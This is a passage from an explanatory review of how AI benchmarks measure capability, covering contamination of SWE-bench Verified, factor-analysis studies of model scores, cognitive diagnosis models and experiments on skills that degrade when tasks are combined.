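The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model with no inside knowledge could therefore hardly score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

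Some models had seen the benchmark's questions or answers in training, which researchers call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some fixes, and Gemini could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

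Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a total score can look reasonable even when it contains both errors. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks.

Even a sound test becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it no longer separates them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study of sixty benchmarks in which Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones.

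### Whether tests with different names rank models differently

Fixing all these faults would not settle whether "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* using Campbell and Fiske's two checks. The checks are that tests of the same thing should agree, and that they should agree more closely than tests of different things do.

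They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen measured capability and were sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 concerned safety, under seven headings such as bias and refusal (declining harmful requests). They set aside four saturated benchmarks and four on which answer formatting distorted the results. For each pair of the remaining 48, they compared how the two benchmarks ranked the models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

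Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed, but scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near or below zero. A word like "bias" may cover several things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly built.

The capability benchmarks did worse on the other check, because scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test often correlated as closely as scores on two reasoning tests. Only summarisation scores were distinct from the rest. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" labelled abilities that vary independently, some models should have done well on one group of tests and badly on the other.

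The researchers repeated the comparison with individual answers. They took two benchmarks at a time and fitted the Rasch model twice, once giving each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They used both versions to predict held-out answers and scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUROC from separate abilities |
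|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning test from another. The bottom row serves as a control. Over-refusal tests are meant to catch models that decline harmless requests, which refusal tests can't detect. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other, so the method can detect a real difference.

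How a benchmark was graded also affected the rankings. Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers produced similar rankings, whatever they were supposed to measure. In a statistical comparison of all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Results for racial and gender bias within one benchmark were more alike than results for gender bias in two different benchmarks.

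A few benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a bias benchmark, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

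The main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. But the study covers only tasks with a single question and answer, so it can't show whether planning or recovering from errors is a distinct ability. The analysis also didn't control for the general ability that may raise all scores together.

Epoch AI found a little more separation between categories in its own collection of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

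Epoch also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the figures, because a model from 2019 loses to one from 2025 on almost any test. Suppose a company releases one model a year for four years, with separate teams working on mathematics and coding. The models score 23, 37, 57 and 83 in mathematics and 19, 43, 57 and 81 in coding. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99. If we subtract the straight-line trend from each set, the correlation falls to exactly zero, because the years that were unusually good for mathematics were, on average, no better than usual for coding.

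### Factor analysis step by step

A table of correlations among dozens of benchmarks is too large to interpret by eye. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced those correlations.

Suppose many models take tests of algebra, coding and history. Algebra correlates 0.72 with coding and 0.63 with history, and coding correlates 0.56 with history. The analyst begins by assuming that one hidden ability produces all three correlations. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with that ability, and the correlation between any two tests should be the product of their loadings:

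$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j.$$

We can calculate each test's loading from the correlations. The square of algebra's loading must be $0.72\times0.63/0.56=0.81$, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for history. The squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the ability accounts for, which is 81% for algebra, 64% for coding and 49% for history. The rest is specific to each test and includes both special skills and measurement error.

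At least four tests are needed to refute the assumption of a single ability, because loadings that fit it can usually be found for any three positive correlations. If geography is the fourth test, and both it and history have loadings of 0.7, the assumption predicts a correlation of 0.49 between them. If the actual correlation is 0.80, the two tests share something besides that ability, and the analyst adds another factor for it.

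The analyst then has to decide how many factors to keep, because adding factors always improves the fit, even when they capture only noise. A common safeguard is parallel analysis, in which the analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding one in the random data. Researchers name each factor themselves, based on which tests have high loadings on it.

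A related method, principal component analysis, also reduces many scores to a few. Kearns explains that it does not account for error in individual benchmarks, so a quirk in the wording of one test can become part of what looks like an ability.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Researchers have applied these methods to language models and found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, couldn't fit a set of abilities taken from human psychology, so they settled on one general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive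 Abilities* (2026) found a single factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found a single factor, using principal components.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variation due to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of the shared part |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
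| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some refer to all the variation in scores and others only to the variation that the tests share. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because three correlated factors and one general factor can describe the same data at different levels of detail. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another (comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling). Psychologists find the same pattern in people, and many describe it as a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top and broad abilities below.

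Sample size accounts for some of the rest. Burnell and colleagues had only 29 models, and their solution fell short of the usual standards of fit. The rule for deciding how many factors to keep also matters. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues, using a more permissive rule than parallel analysis, found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The choice of tests also limits the results, since an ability that no test requires can't appear as a factor. The ADeLe Team writes in its *ADELE technical blog* that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different collection, just as children and adults need different ones.

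The structure may also change over time. Krakauer divided models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. A real decline would mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the earlier group contained eight models and the later one four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a firm conclusion. In Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026, the largest component accounted for 79% of the variation, which gives no sign of a continuing decline, although Zhu used different benchmarks.

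Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports another small departure from a single factor. The largest component accounted for about half the variation in Epoch's data, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The next largest barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models scored high on this second component if they were strong at tasks that require acting with tools but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which suggests that the component reflects what one company chose to work on.

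### Separating model size from ability

Larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), do better at almost everything. A factor that summarises all their scores may therefore reflect little more than their size. This problem doesn't arise with people, who have no equivalent number that predicts most of their test results.

Kearns tried to separate size, ability and error by treating them as links in a chain. Size affects a model's abilities, and the abilities affect its scores, with room for error at each link. For model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters, ability $k$ and task $i$,

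$$a_{kj}=w_k\log n_j+\varepsilon_{kj},\qquad s_{ij}=\sum_k L_{ik}\,a_{kj}+e_{ij}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the effect of size on an ability, $L_{ik}$ is the loading of a task on that ability, and $\varepsilon$ and $e$ are the parts that the statistical model leaves unexplained. AI models of the same size can differ in ability, and those of equal ability can score differently because of a quirk in one task.

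The score $s$ is on a stretched scale. If a model gets a fraction $B$ of the questions right and guessing would give it $c$, then

$$s=\log\frac{B-c}{1-B},$$

apart from constants for the task. On a test with two options per question, a model with 75% correct gets 0, one with 95% gets about 2.2, and one with 99% gets about 3.9. The formula turns the last few percentage points, which are the hardest to gain, into large steps.

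Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he controlled for model size, so size alone doesn't explain why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation and closely tracked model size. Kearns's own statistical model had no dominant factor. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and he concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was an illusion produced by model size.

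His other results suggest that stretching the scale, rather than adding size, broke up the dominant factor. In a version with the stretched scores but without size, the main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. Adding size did improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity, but it made the plain fit to the data slightly worse.

Kearns then compared his method with its main alternative, Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, which use principal component analysis to derive abilities from scores. He hid one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of models on that task, and predicted how the strongest 20% would do. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks.

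The difference between his method and the rival method was far from statistically significant ($p=0.637$). About 70% of the difference comes from a single task, on which both methods did badly. The comparison supports using abilities instead of size alone to predict scores, but it doesn't establish which way of estimating abilities is better.

The three factors make some intuitive sense. One covers counting and simple formulas, another covers sarcasm and everyday causes, and the smallest covers keeping track of changes over many steps. But they also appear in that order as models grow, so they may sort tasks partly by difficulty and only partly by the kind of skill required.

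### Why a structural test and a predictive test disagree

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu corrected for release date instead. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where one organisation, Artificial Analysis, runs every model under the same conditions. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work or require many steps with tools. The others cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts and following instructions.

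Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks don't, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date predicted about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. This just missed the threshold of 15, and Zhu reports it as a failure. The interval around the drop is wide, from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

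In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept one factor, both before and after the adjustment for date. The four did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but none of the standard rules justified that number.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven already explained 77% of the variation, and replacing it with three factor scores raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it appeared individually in three of the four economic benchmarks, so by this test a single number leaves out some useful information.

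The tests give different results partly because their standards are very different. If each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation, the largest factor accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units. The next factor accounted for only 0.91, and it had to exceed 1.57, the level that random data of this size can reach, to count as real. A factor that small can still reduce prediction errors slightly, which is enough to pass the predictive test.

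The tests also address different questions. The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, on average by slightly more than for the economic ones. The result is therefore evidence that the whole collection has more than one dimension, but not that economic work is one of them, particularly since the other three economic benchmarks were always among the eleven used for prediction. Hiding all four at once would be a stricter test, which Zhu acknowledges not having run. The advantage also appears only with linear methods, which fitted best, and reverses with methods based on decision trees.

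Zhu recommends that designers of a new benchmark run both tests and report which of them it passed. A ranking of models released at very different times mostly reflects how new they are, so buyers get a fairer comparison from models released at about the same time.

### One ability, or many that rise together

Nearly every study finds a strong common factor in benchmark scores, but this doesn't show that models have a single general ability. Krakauer cites a distinction from psychology between general intelligence as a statistical summary of scores and as a cause of them. The summary exists whenever scores on different tests rise and fall together. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that this summary could arise without any single cause, because different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

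Epoch AI describes the two possibilities for AI as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Customers want all of them, so developers improve them all before each release, and benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

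The history of language models supports the deep reading. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet they overtook specialised programs at translation, summarisation and other tasks that nobody had trained them for individually. A good deal of common variation also remains when Kearns corrects for model size and when Zhu corrects for date. But neither correction accounts for the fact that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. A fair amount of correlation would therefore remain after these corrections even if the contingent reading were correct.

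There is some direct evidence of separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, which a single ability can't explain. Claude's pattern of strengths suggests that improving a model's use of tools doesn't automatically make it excellent at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be strange if general training were enough. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern only weak evidence and the spending somewhat stronger, though industry-specific training might also improve performance elsewhere.

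To tell these two possibilities apart, Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they can't have been trained on and checking whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which could make such failures look more typical than they are.

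A controlled training experiment would be more decisive. A developer could start with three identical copies of a model and train one only on mathematics, one only on programming and one only on drafting contracts, using the same amount of computation for each. All three would then take tests in every field, including one that none had trained for. If benchmarks measure one general ability, each copy should improve almost as much in the other fields as in its own, whereas if they measure distinct abilities, each should improve only in the field it trained on. The result would most likely fall somewhere in between. Comparing the gains in the untrained fields with the gain in the trained one would show where.

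## Whether component skills can be recovered from whole-task results

Even if AI systems have several distinct abilities, a failed task may not show which of them was missing, as in the earlier example of making tea. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent in a simulated arena that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent has to understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight, remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there over ramps.

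If the agent fails, other tasks can narrow down the cause. For example, if it does well on tasks that need only memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist. How far such inferences can go depends on which tasks are available and how the skills combine.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a task needs two skills, A and B, and an agent succeeds only if it gets both right. If its chances are $a$ and $b$, and one has no effect on the other, it succeeds with probability $ab$. A specialist with chances of 0.9 and 0.4 then succeeds 36% of the time, and so does an all-rounder with 0.6 for both. Tasks that use one of the skills twice separate them:

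| Task | Specialist (A 0.9, B 0.4) | All-rounder (A 0.6, B 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A once, B once | 36% | 36% |
| A twice, B once | 32.4% | 21.6% |
| A once, B twice | 14.4% | 21.6% |

The specialist wins when the task relies more on A, and the all-rounder wins when it relies more on B. Someone who saw only the tie in the top row could not predict either result. Any two chances that multiply to 0.36 would fit that row, so $a$ could be anything from 0.36 to 1.

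### Solving for each skill

The other rows also provide the solution. If a task uses A $n_A$ times and B $n_B$ times, the agent's success rate is $P=a^{n_A}b^{n_B}$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P=n_A\log a+n_B\log b.$$

Two tasks give two equations with two unknowns. For the specialist, subtracting the top row's equation from the middle row's gives $\log a=\log 0.324-\log 0.36$. So $a=0.324/0.36=0.9$ and $b=0.36/0.9=0.4$.

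The tasks have to use the skills in different proportions. A task that used each skill twice would give both agents 12.96%, which is the original 36% squared and so provides no new information about the skills. With more skills, an evaluator needs as many tasks as skills, and the number of times each task uses each skill can't be a linear combination of the counts for the other tasks.

Measured success rates also come from a limited number of attempts, and dividing one estimate by another magnifies the error. With 100 attempts at each of the two tasks, the 95% interval for the specialist's skill at A would run from about 0.61 to 1.32, which barely excludes the all-rounder's 0.6 and includes impossible values above 1. With 10,000 attempts, it would run from 0.87 to 0.94. The evaluator could also narrow the interval with far fewer attempts by using a task that depends more heavily on A, the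 extreme case being a test of A alone. If a task that used A five times and B once replaced the middle row, 100 attempts at each task would give an interval of about 0.81 to 1.00.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation works only if the evaluator knows which skills each task needs, if the skills succeed or fail independently, and if each skill works as well inside a large task as it does alone.

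A skill missing from the list distorts the estimates of the others. Suppose the task that uses A twice also requires keeping track of an intermediate result, which the specialist manages 80% of the time. The specialist's score on that task drops from 32.4% to 25.9%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the extra requirement would calculate $a=0.72$ and $b=0.5$, making the specialist seem worse at A and better at B than it is.

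Success at both skills may also depend on a shared factor, such as how clear the instructions are. For example, an agent might always get both skills right on the half of tasks with clear instructions, but get each right only 20% of the time, independently, on the half with confusing ones. Tested separately, each skill would succeed 60% of the time, and multiplying those rates would predict that the agent completes 36% of whole tasks. It would actually complete 52%, because its successes at A and B tend to fall on the same tasks. An evaluator could correct for this by recording how clear the instructions were, but would first have to notice that clarity matters.

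Researchers in educational testing have long worked on similar problems. They record the skills each question needs in a table called a Q-matrix, and use a cognitive diagnosis model to infer from a pupil's answers which skills the pupil has. In one of the best-known models, DINA, a pupil either has a skill or lacks it. A pupil who has every skill a question needs will answer it correctly unless they slip, and any other pupil will answer it correctly only by guessing.

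Using a skill twice doesn't help in this model, because a pupil who has the skill has it both times. The test instead needs questions that separate the skills. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) explains the problem with skills that appear only together with other skills. If every question that requires borrowing in subtraction also requires finding a common denominator, pupils who can't find a common denominator will fail them all, whether or not they can borrow. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (Gu and Xu, 2017) proves exactly when a DINA test can recover the skills. The condition depends only on the Q-matrix, so a test designer can check it before anyone takes the test.

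The Q-matrix usually comes from expert judgement. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) shows that, under certain conditions, the matrix can also be recovered from the answers, though someone still has to name each skill.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the DINA model to benchmark answers. *SkillEval* (2026) builds its Q-matrix by having a language model propose the skills behind each question in five benchmarks, then grouping similar proposals. Its check on the Q-matrix tests whether the listed skills are needed, but not whether any needed skills are missing, so it would not catch the kind of omission that turned 0.9 into 0.72 above.

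### When one skill makes up for another

Multiplying the chances assumes that the skills are non-compensating, meaning that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. An agent that can't see its target gains nothing from being able to walk to it. Other skills do compensate. Someone looking for a shop might find it by reading a map or by asking for directions, and needs only one of the two to work. If the two methods succeed independently, the chance of success is

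$$1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

Under this rule, the specialist succeeds 94% of the time and the all-rounder 84%, so they no longer tie. The rule also changes what a score implies about the component skills. If an agent with two equal skills completes 36% of its tasks, each skill works 60% of the time if the task needs both, but only 20% of the time if either is enough. The evaluator can't tell from the score which rule applies.

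Burden and colleagues have the evaluator use knowledge of the task to choose in advance how to combine the skills. The rule is a product when strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another, a sum when it can, and a generalised mean for cases in between. They tested the approach on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in a simulated arena, using 69 tasks in which an agent had to reach a visible reward. For each task, they recorded the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind the agent. Size determined how much the task demanded of the agent's vision, with smaller rewards demanding more, and distance did the same for navigation, with farther rewards demanding more. They used an S-shaped curve to convert the gap between each ability and its demand into a probability, then multiplied the two probabilities. They also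 allowed for random noise and for an agent's preference for turning left or right.

Their method then estimated the abilities that would best explain each agent's successes and failures. The best agents, with success rates of up to 99%, were near the top of both scales, and the worst were near the bottom. Some of the middle agents were noticeably better at one ability than the other. Unlike factor analysis, the method can build a profile from one agent's results, since it doesn't rely on comparisons between agents. But the profile's accuracy depends on how well the evaluator has described what each task demands.

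### Rotating the axes of a latent model

When researchers don't know what each task demands, they often let a statistical model find the abilities. In a typical model with two latent abilities, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

$$w_1\theta_1+w_2\theta_2-d,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the system's abilities, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are how much the task relies on each, and $d$ is the task's difficulty. This is also a compensating model, because a high $\theta_1$ can make up for a low $\theta_2$.

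Suppose the fitted model assigns abilities of 3 and 1 to a system and weights of 1 and 1 to a task. Together they contribute $3+1=4$. If we draw the abilities and the weights as arrows on graph paper, then turn the axes by 45 degrees and leave the arrows in place, the abilities become 2.83 and −1.41, and the weights become 1.41 and 0. The contribution is still $1.41\times2.83=4$.

The same holds for every system and every task, so the turn doesn't change the model's predictions. But it completely changes the description of the abilities. Before the turn, we might have said that the system was strong in reasoning and weaker in knowledge, and that the task needed both. After it, we would say that the task needs only one ability, and that the other is something like a leaning towards knowledge over reasoning. We can't tell which description is right from any amount of this kind of data, because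 both predict the same results.

Analysts usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, such as one in which each test relies mainly on one ability. This convention is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the system has those abilities and not others. To fix the axes, the evaluator needs outside knowledge, for example that one task doesn't require B and another doesn't require A. The calculation with logarithms avoids this problem because the evaluator already knows how many times each task uses each skill.

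### The same skill inside a larger task

The assumption that a skill works equally well alone and inside a larger task is open to direct testing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured models' skills separately, calculated how well each model should then do on a larger task, and compared this with how well it did. They call the result goal-directedness, and define it as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The formula is

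$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on the larger task, and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random. $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average score that an agent with the model's measured skills could reach. A model that makes full use of its skills gets 1, even if those skills are weak, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

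The tasks involve virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, this is 0.9 cm, and averaging four readings halves the standard deviation.

To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the larger task 10,000 times:

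1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when measuring was its only task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 16.8 cm and the model's real towers averaged 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness would be $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) = 1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67.

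Three other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the researchers tell the model the height of each block, and it only has to name the best arrangement. They test separately how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it works out the tower heights, and how well it picks the best arrangement. In another, the model also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

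The researchers ran eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their margins of error include 1.

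Longer conversations don't fully explain the drop. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The size of the drop also depended on the skill and the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as well within the larger task as they did when tested on building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when tested separately, yet did no better than the others on the larger task. An evaluator therefore can't account for the drop by subtracting a fixed amount from separate test results. However, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that part of the shortfall is a stable trait of each model.

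Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a lack of motivation rather than of skill. This has some support, since telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, although they remained well below the predicted height. But the formula would give the same result if the models lacked a skill that nobody had tested, such as judging how precise a measurement the larger task needs. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. This makes a basic misunderstanding unlikely, but a model can know that it should measure the blocks and still misjudge how many readings to take.

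### Results from newer models

All eight models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the block experiments on newer ones. But several studies from 2026 have looked for the same kind of drop in other tasks.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts. They put several of these questions in one prompt and compared the results with fresh attempts at single questions. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points, and the accuracy of smaller models often fell much further. Nearly all the answers were well within the models' length limits.

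The researchers traced the problem to effort. In the open models, whose reasoning they could measure, the amount of reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions $k$:

$$\frac{\text{reasoning per question with }k\text{ questions}}{\text{reasoning on the question alone}}\approx k^{m}.$$

The median value of $m$ was −0.54, so a question in a group of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it would have got alone. This usually didn't reduce accuracy on easy questions, but it often did on questions that needed long reasoning. For a given model, much the same questions were affected across groups of different sizes (correlation 0.81), but the affected questions differed more between models (0.24). A tester could therefore learn which of a model's skills are fragile, but couldn't assume that the same skills are fragile in another model.

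Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found a similar effect with only two problems in a prompt. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82.8% to 67.0%, and it wrote about two fifths less reasoning per problem. On GPQA-Diamond, its reasoning shrank by a similar proportion, but its accuracy hardly changed. In a related experiment with irrelevant text in the prompt, most of the lost reasoning was the checking that models normally do after reaching a first possible answer. This resembles the block experiments, in which models took fewer readings.

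The questions in both studies were unrelated, so the models did not have to combine anything. The studies show that a model can answer a question less carefully when the prompt contains others, even if the questions do not depend on each other.

### Skills that fail in combination

When the parts of a task depend on one another, a low score on the whole does not by itself show that the skills got worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, observes that agents that meet most of a plan's individual requirements often fail the plan as a whole. Multiplication alone could produce this, since an agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time will meet all of them only 36% of the time. The relevant quantity is the compositionality gap, which *LEAD* (2026) describes as the difference between the success rate on the whole task and the product of the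 success rates on its parts.

Whole-task success is sometimes lower than the product of the component success rates. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports tests on web pages assembled from familiar components, such as forms and menus. When the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 46%, and that of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 85% to 19%. If the components were equally hard and independent, the expected success rates with eight components would be $0.97^{8/3}$, or 92%, and $0.85^{8/3}$, or 65%. The larger pages might have contained harder components, but that would have to account for a gap of about 46 percentage points for each model.

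A more controlled experiment suggests that a skill may not have a fixed success rate. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught small language models simple operations on strings of digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns the result into 66747328. Each skill was a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers that the researchers put before the input without changing the model. When they ran two skills separately, giving the first skill's output to the second, average accuracy was 88% to 100%. When they put both blocks before one input, average accuracy was at most 6.4%.

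The researchers then retrained each skill alongside particular partners, and the median accuracy of the combinations rose to 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. But when they swapped the partners for other blocks that did the same operations, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone. No single value of $a$ or $b$ could describe such skills, because each skill's success depended on which version of its partner was present. But these were separately trained additions to small models, and skills a model learns together in ordinary training may combine much better. The same skills usually combined well with operations the models already knew.

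Practice on whole tasks seems to help models combine skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained small models either on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved both. In the hardest setting, which required models to combine results from separate branches of a calculation, models trained on single operations did those operations almost perfectly but soon failed nearly every whole task as the problems grew. Small errors that add up over a long calculation explain part of this failure, but the near-perfect scores on single operations did not predict it.

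### Looking inside the model

If an evaluator can't tell from behaviour which skill failed, they can try to observe the skills inside the model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect one of them to be there. It proves that any agent that reliably reaches a sufficiently varied set of goals over several steps must have learned to predict its environment. The proof includes a procedure for extracting those predictions from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. As in the example with two skills, the information comes from variety in the tasks. No one has a similar proof for planning, self-checking or the other skills.

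Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and examined its internals. The model was given a whole grid of squares as text and had to move to a goal one step at a time. The researchers compared each move with the shortest route. About 97% of moves were optimal on grids seven squares wide, and about 79% on grids 15 squares wide. These figures don't show whether the model misread the grid or read it correctly and chose a bad move.

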